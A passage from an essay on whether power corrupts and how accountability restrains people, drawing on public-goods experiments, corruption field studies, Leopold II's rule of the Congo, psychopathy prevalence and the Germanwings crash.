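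Thibault Le Texier went through the Stanford archives and interviewed some participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the organisers had told the guards what results they hoped for, and had given them rules and a timetable taken largely from an earlier student project. The student who played the warden urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. Some guards thought they were helping the researchers and didn't realise the researchers were studying them too. Zimbardo rejected much of the criticism and argued that asking guards to be firm is different from asking them to be cruel. That is a fair point about the worst abuses, which some guards seem to have invented themselves. But even by his own account, only about a third of the guards were tyrannical.

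The men may also have been unusual before they arrived. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of an advertisement like Zimbardo's, one for a psychological study "of prison life" and one that left out those words. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and the wish to dominate, and lower on empathy. Zimbardo assigned guards and prisoners at random, so this can't explain why the two groups behaved differently, but it makes the guards a poor guide to how most people would use such power.

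Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison in 2001 for the BBC, with 15 men and no instructions to be harsh. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority and couldn't agree on how to use it. The prisoners united against them, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule. Prisoners and guards then set up a commune in which everyone was supposed to be equal. It soon ran into trouble, and several of the men began to plan a much harsher regime. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day.

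The BBC guards knew that they would be on television, which is a strong form of accountability, so their mildness proves little about how guards behave when nobody is watching. The study does refute the idea that a uniform and a set of keys are enough to make people tyrants. Reicher and Haslam argue that people become oppressive when they identify with a group and believe in its cause. Their explanation fits the Stanford experiment quite well if the guards there thought they were being tough for the good of the experiment. It also fits the end of the BBC study, when the men who wanted a harsh regime hoped it would restore order.

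### From three followers to a country

In the experiments with real power, giving leaders a more selfish option raised the share of selfish decisions by roughly 17 to 29 percentage points. That is a large effect for a few dollars, and the leaders had no history of seeking power. Still, about a fifth of the most powerful Swiss leaders in the first experiment turned the money down. Nearly all the leaders were business students in their early twenties, and nobody knows whether people of other ages and occupations would have done the same.

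These leaders took money, which most people find much easier than causing pain. At worst, they could leave a fellow student with almost no pay for a short experiment. Milgram's free-choice version suggests that many people who would do this would still refuse to hurt anyone physically. So power could make embezzlement common among rulers while murder stayed rare, unless the rulers had something to gain from it.

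Real rulers often have something to gain from harming others, because they can lose power. The Swiss leaders could not be replaced by a rival or overthrown by their followers, so they never felt the fear that Hobbes said leads people to strike first. Laboratory experiments therefore leave out what may be the most common motive for political killing. They also leave out the ministers and courts that might restrain a ruler.

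The experiments provide the least evidence about the effects of holding power for a long time. People who say that power corrupts usually mean that it does so over years, as a ruler gets used to obedience and stops hearing criticism. The 96 Swiss leaders whose power stayed the same had complete control over somebody else's pay and were hardly any more selfish at the end than at the start. But they made only 15 decisions, and no one flattered them in between.

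## What changes when people must answer for what they do

The Swiss leaders kept their power whatever they did with it. Researchers can also keep people's power the same and change only whether somebody can hold them to account. If a cashier takes money only in the weeks when the manager doesn't count it, her character can't explain the difference between weeks, because it didn't change.

### A game about paying one's share

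Economists study this with the *public-goods game*, in which a group does best if everybody contributes, but each member does best by leaving it to the rest. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, report a well-known version that 112 students played in Zurich. Each student in a group of four received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever had put it there. A player who contributed g tokens therefore earned

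20 − g + 0.4 × (the group's total contributions)

A contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it up.

| What the four players do | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

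Each student played ten rounds like this and ten more in which players could see one another's contributions and pay to punish. One punishment point cost the punisher a token and took away 10% of the other player's earnings for that round. Further points cost more. If each of the three contributors in the second row of the table gives the free rider one point, he loses 30% of his 44 tokens and keeps 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing.

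But each contributor spent a token to punish, and a selfish player would never do that in the last round, when there is no future behaviour to influence. If everyone were selfish and knew it, no one would expect to be punished in the last round or, by the same logic, in any earlier round, so the option to punish would make no difference to what people contributed.

It made an enormous difference. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the computer reshuffled others after every round.

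| Average contribution, out of 20 | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Reshuffled groups, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed groups, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In one session, contributions had fallen to about 2 tokens by the tenth round. When the experimenters introduced punishment in the next round, contributions jumped before anyone had punished anybody, and then climbed to 13. In the sessions that started with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as the experimenters removed it.

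Punishing also destroys money, and at first it destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, fixed groups were earning about 20% more and reshuffled groups about 10% more.

Fehr and Gächter ran another version in 2002, in which no two players met twice. Sigmund (2007) points out in a review that under these rules, a punisher who reforms a free rider helps strangers but gains nothing. Players punished free riders anyway, apparently because free riders made them angry.

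Without punishment, contributions can collapse even when few players want to exploit the others. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who will contribute when others do, but want to give a little less than the others. If every player gave 80% of the previous round's average, an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round would fall to 1.3 by the tenth.

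### Free riders who pay up

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) examines who changes when punishment becomes possible, which the averages don't show. The researchers first asked people how much they would contribute for each amount that the others might give. About 49% would give more when others gave more, and 27% would give nothing regardless. The analysis left out the rest, who fitted neither description. Everyone then played a single round of the ordinary game, with or without punishment.

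Without punishment, the free riders contributed 1.85 tokens on average and the cooperators 7.39. With punishment, the cooperators' contributions hardly changed, and the free riders contributed almost as much. An observer who saw only the game with punishment could barely have told the two groups apart. The exact amounts are uncertain because only 22 free riders played that version.

The free riders also punished others about as readily as the cooperators did. Among players who met someone less generous than themselves, 57% of free riders and 44% of cooperators paid to punish, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging for anyone designing institutions, because it means people who would break a rule unwatched can still help enforce it.

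When experimenters made a minority of players immune to punishment, those players learned, on average, to stop contributing, even though most people around them were cooperating. Many of them went on punishing others, much like an official who enforces a law that nobody can enforce against him.

### Cities where generous people get punished

Players can punish anyone, including the people who contribute most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities who played the game in fixed groups of four, with and without punishment. Each token spent on punishment now took three tokens from the punished player. The table gives average contributions over ten rounds in nine of the cities.

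| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat and Minsk contributed slightly more than students in Boston, and more than twice as much as students in Melbourne. These contributions were not enough to predict how much each group would contribute when punishment was allowed. In five of the 16 cities, punishment had no significant effect on contributions.

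People punished free riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere. The cities differed much more in *antisocial punishment*, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as you did. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people punished generous players as harshly as stingy ones. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (the rank correlation was −0.90) and the less effect punishment had on free riders. A player who expects to lose money whatever she contributes has little reason to contribute more.

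Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Players couldn't see who had punished them, but in most cities those who lost points in one round punished generous players more heavily in the next, perhaps guessing that they were responsible. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where surveys find people more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the police and courts are weaker. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal punishment works best alongside good formal law, rather than as a substitute for it. The evidence for this is only a correlation across 16 cities, with one group of students in each, and it doesn't show what causes what.

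*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that punishing generous people can help sustain cooperation when people who match others' contributions punish those who give no matter what, presumably because unconditional givers are easy to exploit. But in the 16 cities, groups with more antisocial punishment went on to contribute less.

### Which audience, and when

Accountability can change how people behave without improving their judgment. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when it reduces errors of judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose opinion they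 don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

A manager has to choose between two suppliers. If she knows her boss prefers the first, she can satisfy him by choosing it without thinking about the second. If he asks for her reasons after she has signed a contract, she will look for arguments that she chose well. But if she learns before choosing that she will have to explain her choice to a panel whose preferences she can't guess, her safest course is to look for weaknesses in both suppliers.

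The audience also matters outside psychology laboratories. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. Hall (2015) lists other side effects of accountability from earlier research, including wasted resources and more stereotyping by age.

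The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments in which people did better when they had to justify how they made a decision and not only how it turned out, but it adds that this approach has blind spots. An obvious danger is that officials learn to document their decisions well without making better ones.

A manager still has reason to count the till, because the count can prevent theft even if it doesn't improve the cashier's judgment. More worryingly, the research on conformity suggests that people who must answer to someone tend to do what that person wants, so whether accountability does any good depends on who that person is. In Milgram's experiments, the participants who played the teacher were accountable to an experimenter who wanted them to continue giving shocks.

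Stefanie Northover and colleagues found in two 2017 meta-analyses that pictures of eyes had no overall effect on generosity. They combined experiments that followed a 2006 study by Melissa Bateson and colleagues, in which people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when the notice above it showed a pair of eyes instead of flowers. After that study, some psychologists thought that even a picture of an audience would be enough to change how people act.

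### Diplomats who could park anywhere

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York park illegally and ignore the tickets. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel used the city's records to compare diplomats from nearly 150 countries, who all parked in the same city and went unpunished. Between 1997 and 2002 the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

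Kuwait's diplomats had about 249 unpaid tickets each per year, and Egypt's about 141. Those from about twenty countries, including Norway, Sweden, Japan and Canada, had none. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally left more tickets unpaid, though there were exceptions such as Colombia, whose diplomats had none. Fisman and Miguel concluded that people carry the norms of their home country with them, even to a city where nobody enforces those norms.

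New York City gained the power to take away diplomatic plates and special parking permits from repeat offenders, and the US government could deduct 110% of a country's unpaid parking fines from its foreign aid. Unpaid tickets then fell by about 98%. The average Kuwaiti diplomat went from 249 unpaid tickets a year to less than one.

The same data support both disposition and enforcement as explanations of good conduct. Without enforcement, a Kuwaiti diplomat got about 249 more parking tickets a year than a Norwegian one. Enforcement almost eliminated the difference. The Norwegians' record is evidence of disposition, since they too could have parked illegally without paying. But it is a modest test, because parking by a fire hydrant is much less serious than embezzlement.

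The first difference may have causes other than home norms. Governments choose their diplomats, and one that gives posts to the president's friends may send people who are worse than the average citizen. Diplomats from countries where opinion was hostile to the United States also left more tickets unpaid, so some of them may have had partly political motives. Neither point affects the second result much, because enforcement changed behaviour across nearly all countries within months. The records don't show how much of the fall came from diplomats parking legally and how much from them paying their fines, but either would be an improvement.

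### Roads with gravel missing

Diplomats all got the same new rules at the same time, so Fisman and Miguel had no random comparison group. Benjamin Olken had one in his study of 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to build a road with public money. Normally, the chance of a government audit was about 4%. After the villages had received the money but before they started building, Olken told a random selection of them that auditors would certainly come.

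To estimate theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to measure how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Olken's team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The difference between a village's reported spending and what the road should have cost was about 28% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and about 19% in villages certain to be audited.

The certainty of an audit reduced the missing money by about a third. Officials continued to steal even when they knew that auditors were coming. They could still expect to get away with a good deal, because the auditors mostly found faults in procedure, such as missing receipts, which seldom lead to prosecution. Some also found other ways to benefit. In audited villages, project officials' relatives were more likely to get paid work on the road, which an auditor would have found harder to object to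 than missing gravel.

In other villages, Olken encouraged ordinary people to do the watching by inviting them in large numbers to the meetings where officials explained the accounts, and sometimes handing out anonymous comment forms. On average this made little difference. Villagers did seem to prevent some theft of wages, since a worker can easily tell when he has been paid for four days instead of five. But officials made up for it by taking more from the budget for materials, which was harder to notice because few people can tell by looking at a road how much gravel is in it.

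### Mayors who can't stand again

Most elected politicians answer mainly to voters, but those in their last permitted term do not face re-election. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used reports from a federal programme that chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their spending of federal money. In 476 municipalities, mayors in their first term had misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their second. The gap was larger where people had less access to news and where the courts were weaker, perhaps because the prospect of re-election does less to restrain mayors who already fear journalists and judges.

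Only the audits were assigned by lottery, so second-term mayors, who had already won twice, may differ from first-term mayors in more than their hope of re-election. If voters remove corrupt mayors, those who reach a second term should be more honest by nature, and the 27% figure understates how much the hope of re-election restrains people. If stolen money helps to win elections, second-term mayors may be less honest by nature, and the figure overstates the effect. They have also had more time to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and separately with first-term mayors who had previous experience in politics. The gap remained in both comparisons.

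Elections can improve government by giving politicians a reason to behave and by removing bad ones, but the first effect can interfere with the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country elects 100 new mayors, 40 of whom would steal if it were safe. The hope of a second term restrains 30 of them, so only 10% of the mayors steal in their first term. Voters find out about eight of those ten and remove them, but they can't identify the 30 who behaved well to get re-elected. Of the 92 mayors who win a second term, 32 would therefore steal if it were safe, and stealing is safer now that they have no second term left to win. If they all do, about 35% of second-term mayors steal.

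Elections can improve government by giving governors a reason to perform well and by letting voters keep the better ones. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) used differences in American states' term limits to study these effects separately. They first compared first-term governors who could stand again with those who could not. Neither group had yet won re-election, so a difference between them should reflect the incentive. They then compared re-elected governors with first-term governors, allowing for whether each could stand again. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could stand again and under those who had been re-elected. Elections therefore seemed to have both effects, although re-elected governors may have done better because they were more experienced, not because they were better governors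 to begin with.

In Brazil, fear of the courts also seems to matter a lot. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan reported in 2018 that auditing a municipality reduced later corruption there by about 8%. They attributed most of this reduction to mayors' fear of legal trouble, rather than to fear of voters or to voters choosing better mayors.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 until his death in 1909. For 23 of those years he also ruled the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium that other governments had recognised as his personal possession rather than Belgium's. The comparison is unusual because the same man ruled both countries at the same time, so differences between them can't be due to one having a worse person in charge.

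In Belgium, no act of the king took effect unless a minister signed it too, and the minister had to answer to parliament. Leopold complained about these limits but lived with them. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and, in 1893, gave the vote to all adult men, though some got two or three votes. In the Congo he ruled by decree. His officials demanded rubber from villages. His soldiers took women hostage until the men brought enough, and they burned villages that refused and shot people. Some units had to account for each cartridge they fired by bringing back a severed hand.

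Nobody counted the population beforehand, so the number of deaths is unknown. Estimates of the fall in population range from about one million to more than ten million. Much of the fall came from disease, hunger and a lower birth rate, as well as killing.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Ethan's father, has used Leopold to argue that a ruler's conduct depends on how many people he needs to keep him in power. He and his co-authors call these people the *winning coalition*. Suppose a ruler has $100 million, which he can either divide among his supporters or spend on a water system worth $300 to everybody. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give them $100,000 each, which is worth far more to them than the water system. If he needs a million, he can give them only $100 each, and the water system is the better way to keep them loyal. The two options are equal at about 333,000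 supporters, so a ruler who cares only about staying in office will look corrupt if he needs fewer than that and public-spirited if he needs more.

On this account, Leopold was much the same man in Brussels as in the Congo, but in the Congo he needed only a small number of officers, officials and investors, so he had little need to care about the Congolese. The account explains Belgium less well. Before 1893 only about one Belgian in fifty could vote, and Leopold needed the support of very few workers to stay on the throne, yet he didn't take their wives hostage. Belgian soldiers did kill strikers in 1886, but nothing in Belgium came close to the terror used to collect rubber in the Congo. Belgians who had no vote were probably protected by courts, newspapers and ministers who had to live among the people they governed.

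The comparison also has serious confounds. Leopold and most of his officers thought Africans were inferior, so Leopold may have been willing to do things to them that he would not have done to Belgians even as an absolute king. He never visited the Congo, and it is easier to ignore the suffering of people one has never met. There was also more to gain from terror in the Congo. The price of rubber rose after the invention of the inflatable tyre, and officials could force untrained villagers to collect wild rubber, while a Belgian coal mine or steelworks could not have run that way.

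French companies on the other side of the Congo river also took hostages and forced people to collect rubber, although France was a republic whose voters could remove the government. Those voters had little reason to ask where the rubber came from. This suggests that accountability protects the people a ruler must answer to, and may do nothing for anyone else.

Leopold eventually had to answer to others. Missionaries collected photographs and testimony, the British consul Roger Casement wrote a damning report, and the journalist E. D. Morel built an international campaign around such evidence. Leopold paid for favourable newspaper articles and appointed a commission of inquiry, but it confirmed many of the accusations. In 1908 Belgium took the Congo from him. The worst of the rubber terror declined in these years, though forced labour continued under the Belgian state. Adam Hochschild writes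 in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that before the handover Leopold spent eight days having the records of his Congo state burned, which suggests that he cared how others would judge him.

### What is left without enforcement

Some good conduct persists without enforcement, but much of it doesn't last. Fehr and Gächter cite an analysis of 12 earlier public-goods experiments without punishment. Players started by contributing 40% to 60% of their money on average, though they could have kept all of it. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

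The first figure counts against Glaucon's view, and the second shows how much people's generosity depends on what others do. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) found that people playing a prisoner's dilemma without punishment cooperated about as often as their partners did. Such people work well with other cooperators, but they may stop contributing after meeting a few free riders, even if they would have preferred to continue.

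A short message appealing to players' goodwill can also stop the decline. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017), players who saw such a message kept cooperation high over many rounds without any punishment. The message may have worked partly by convincing each player that the others would contribute. It would do less to restrain people who don't care what the others do, who made up more than a quarter of the players in the experiment by Weber and colleagues.

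The field studies found more honesty, but they don't remove all accountability. Even with a 4% chance of an audit, nearly three quarters of the money for the Javanese roads went into the roads, though the village officials still had neighbours and superiors to answer to. Second-term mayors in Brazil stole only a small part of the money they controlled, but they could still go to prison. The diplomats came closer to having no one to answer to, and those from about twenty countries parked legally or paid their fines for five years, but nobody has found a comparable group that was as honest when in control of public money.

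## How rare harmful people are, and how often they gain power

The experiments and field studies so far mostly compared averages, which can hide a few dangerous people. A town with 10,000 honest people and one arsonist is honest on average, but the arsonist could still burn it down. The danger from the worst people depends on how many there are and whether they tend to end up in charge.

### One per cent of Swedes

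The best count of violent people comes from Sweden, where everyone has a personal number that lets researchers match court records to the whole population. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) counts violent crime convictions from 1973 to 2004 among nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980.

| Violent-crime convictions | People | Share of population | Share of all convictions |
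|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | – |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

People with at least three convictions made up 1% of the population and accounted for 63% of the convictions. Chance can't explain this concentration. There was about one conviction for every ten people, so if everyone had been equally likely to receive each one, only about 350 people would have had three or more, but 24,342 did.

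After a first conviction, 44% of offenders got a second. Of those, 59% got a third, and 68% of that group got a fourth. This pattern could mean that a few people are persistently more violent than the rest, or that one conviction makes another more likely, for instance because the police watch known offenders or employers won't hire them.

Convictions are also an incomplete measure of crime. A lot of violence, especially at home, never reaches court, and offenders who are easily caught collect more convictions than those who commit as many crimes but avoid arrest. Falk and colleagues left out sexual offences, first-generation immigrants and offences committed before age 15. They also warn that violence may be less concentrated among a small group of people in countries that have more of it.

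As with the cashier, the register can't show how many of the other 96% would be violent if they didn't risk prison.

### Counting psychopaths

Someone can also be dangerous without breaking the law. Psychologists who look for such people mostly study *psychopathy*, a personality with shallow emotions, little remorse and a readiness to use others, often behind a charming manner. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults, none from prisons or clinics. They estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but estimates from individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

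Much of this spread comes from how researchers measure psychopathy. The standard instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor interviews the person, reads files about their past and scores them on 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Studies that used the checklist or its short version found a rate of 1.2%, compared with 5.4% in studies that used other methods, mostly questionnaires people fill in about themselves.

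Both figures have weaknesses. Hare developed his checklist with prisoners, and it includes points for juvenile delinquency and for breaking the terms of parole, so a swindler who has never been arrested can't easily reach 30. A questionnaire can identify him, but only if he answers honestly. Three of the questionnaire studies also used a cutoff that largely determines the result. They counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people will do so whatever the test measures.

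The highest rate of psychopathy in the review, 12.9%, was for people who worked in certain organisations, compared with 8.1% for students and 1.9% for community samples. The 12.9% figure does not prove that psychopaths are more likely to reach senior positions. It comes from only three samples totalling 668 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%. Only one sample consisted of managers and executives. Another covered purchasing and supply staff, and the third was from an advertising agency where nearly half the participants had low-level jobs.

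The same research group later applied six definitions of psychopathy to a sample of 682 Spanish adults and found low rates under all of them (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*). So full psychopathy is probably rare, but whether it affects one person in a hundred or one in twenty depends on the definition.

### A matter of degree

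Psychopathy is one of several *dark traits*, which also include narcissism, sadism, spitefulness and Machiavellianism, the cold manipulation of others. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) argue in *The dark core of personality* that these traits share a core, which they call the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. D is the tendency to pursue one's own gain while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others, and people with one dark trait likewise tend to have more of the others.

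The difference between disregarding, accepting and provoking harm would matter a great deal in a ruler. A ruler who disregards harm might build a dam without asking whether anyone lives in the valley, and might stop if told that people do. One who accepts harm knows about the villages and floods them because he wants the electricity. One who provokes harm builds the dam to drown the villagers, and would do so even if the country had plenty of electricity.

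Everyone has some level of D. Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly favours a continuum between psychopaths and everybody else, with psychopathy as an extreme form of ordinary personality. The share of people who count as psychopaths therefore depends on where psychologists draw the line, just as the share who count as tall depends on the height chosen. If 1% of people are above the line, many of the next 4% will be almost as callous.

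On a continuum, small differences in the average can also have large effects at the extreme. Suppose that callousness follows a bell curve and that the most callous 1% of people are dangerous. If the members of a profession are on average half a standard deviation more callous than other people, most of them would still seem normal, but about 3.4% would be dangerous, more than three times the usual share.

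### Three promotions

A rare trait can become common at the top of an organisation if people who have it are more likely to be promoted at every stage. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 employees have a harmful trait. At each of three rounds of promotion, 30% of the employees with the trait move up, compared with 10% of those without it.

| Stage | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
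|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| After one promotion | 300 | 9,900 | 2.9% |
| After two | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| After three | 27 | 99 | 21.4% |

More than a fifth of this company's top managers have the trait, even though no one there set out to promote harmful people and 97% of the people with the trait never reached the top.

The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If people with the trait were 1.5 times as likely to win each promotion, they would hold 3.3% of the top jobs, and if they were 1.2 times as likely, 1.7%. If they were half as likely, they would hold about one top job in 800. We therefore can't draw conclusions about real companies from this example until somebody measures the advantage.

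Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled earlier research on psychopathic tendencies and leadership and found only a weak link between these tendencies and becoming a leader. The analysis covered 92 separate samples, according to Medical Brief, a medical news service. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a true psychopath. But they add that organisations completely fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies, while women who behave in stereotypically male ways are penalised for it.

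A weak link fits an advantage of 1.2 much better than one of 3. But the link describes people across the whole range of scores. The most extreme 1% may be unusually good at gaining power, or so unpleasant that nobody promotes them. A study of people who already lead also can't separate Acton's two claims, because power may have made them more callous.

Testing people before they have any power avoids this problem. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) followed up two groups, of 457 and 214 people, who had taken personality tests as students in the United States. About 14 years later, the selfish and aggressive people had no more power in their organisations than the kind ones, even where the culture was combative. Sociable and assertive people did have more power.

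The researchers found that disagreeable people intimidated others more at work, which helped them gain power, but were also less generous, which lost them allies. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The results are precise enough to rule out a large advantage for ordinary unpleasantness, though not a small one. They are weaker evidence about psychopaths, who are much rarer and often charming. Only about a third of the former students in the larger group replied, although those who did had similar personalities to those who didn't.

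This is only partly reassuring. If 1% of people are harmful and they are as likely as anyone else to rise, they would hold about ten of a country's 1,000 most powerful jobs. Careers in ordinary companies are also a poor guide to the violent struggles that brought men like Stalin to power.

### Who wants to work for the state

Selection starts before anybody is promoted, when people decide which jobs to apply for. In an experiment in India, dishonest students were more likely than honest ones to want government jobs (Hanna and Wang, 2017, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*). An experiment on students in Denmark found the opposite (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*).

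Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher totals. About 34% reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest people would reach. The half of students who reported higher totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That difference could be due to chance, but the link was clearer when the analysis used each student's exact total. Students who gave less to charity in another task were also more likely to want a government job.

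People who report high dice totals also seem to be more dishonest outside the laboratory. Hanna and Wang gave the same task to government nurses whose attendance had been checked at random over two years. Nurses who reported high totals were about seven percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

In Copenhagen, Barfort and colleagues had 862 students of law, economics and political science guess the result of a die roll 40 times. These subjects matter for power, since about 40% of Danish members of parliament have a degree in one of them. The students kept each guess in their heads, saw the roll and only then reported what they had guessed. An honest person should be right about one time in six, so the researchers estimated how often each student cheated as

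6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

Someone who claims 20 correct guesses out of 40 has an estimated cheating rate of 6/5 × (1/2 − 1/6), or 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for other students.

The countries probably differ because of what students expect to earn in government. Danish officials are paid less than they would be in private firms, and they rarely take the real opportunities they have for corruption. Students who care most about money therefore look for work elsewhere. In India, where corruption is much more common, a dishonest student may expect bribes to add to his salary. Barfort and colleagues also asked students to choose between public and private jobs at nine pay gaps, and found that higher government pay would attract more of the dishonest students. This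 complicates the common remedy of paying officials enough that they don't need bribes.

If the prospect of bribes does attract dishonest students in India, audits and courts could help both by restraining officials and by deterring dishonest people from applying. But India and Denmark differ in many other respects, and a small Indonesian study that Barfort and colleagues cite found no link in either direction. All these students also only said what job they would like. Most will never hold high office, and nobody has given the same dice test to a large group of people who later ran for president.

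### A thousand people, or a million

Who gains power matters less if people can do enormous harm without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a world in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that if physics had been slightly different, people might have been able to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never try it, but Bostrom thinks any large population includes some who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

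A little arithmetic shows why even a tiny residual could be fatal. Suppose that n people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of using them in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody does so is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| People with the means | Yearly chance that each misuses them | Chance of a year without misuse | Chance of ten such years in a row |
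|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |

The group in the second row is far more dangerous than the group in the first because it has a thousand times as many people, even though each of them is a hundred times more trustworthy. The risk would stay the same only if people became more trustworthy as fast as the means of destruction spread.

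Independence here means that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's. This is often false, because people imitate attacks they see in the news and join violent movements together. Suppose instead that the thousand people all obeyed one leader, who had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ordering an attack in any given year. The chance of a year without attacks would rise from 90% to 99.99%, but if the leader did order one, there would be a thousand attacks at once.

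The formula also treats everyone as equally dangerous, but this matters much less. If 999 people would never cause a catastrophe and one had a 10% chance of doing so each year, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would again be 90%. Finding that one person would remove the whole risk, but when threats are rare, false alarms vastly outnumber them. If ten people in a million are dangerous, a test that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 harmless people.

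### The pilot behind the door

Airlines screen their pilots about as carefully as any employer does. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out. Lubitz set the autopilot to descend and crashed the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board.

Lubitz had suffered from severe depression several years earlier, and the authorities had let him fly on condition that it did not return. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended that he go to a psychiatric hospital, but Lubitz didn't tell the airline. French investigators concluded that he had planned to kill himself, so a test for sadism or psychopathy might well have missed him. Nearly all pilots with depression are harmless. The investigators noted that fear of losing their licence discourages pilots from reporting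 such problems. A strict rule against flying with depression can therefore make dangerous cases harder to find.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. That protection gave whoever was inside the cockpit complete control over everyone else on board. On this flight, the door kept out the captain as he tried to break it down.

European regulators then recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, though they relaxed the advice the following year. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding to do something terrible, a rule that makes it impossible without two people lowers the chance to 1 in 100 million, provided they decide independently. In practice the protection is weaker, because one person may be able to deceive or overpower the other.

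Pilots deserve passengers' trust, since deliberate crashes are extremely rare among the tens of millions of airline flights each year. But society can survive an occasional deliberate crash, like the one Andreas Lubitz caused, only because each pilot controls a single plane. If every pilot had the lives of a whole country in their hands, even a much lower rate would be unacceptable.

### Skill, allies and patience

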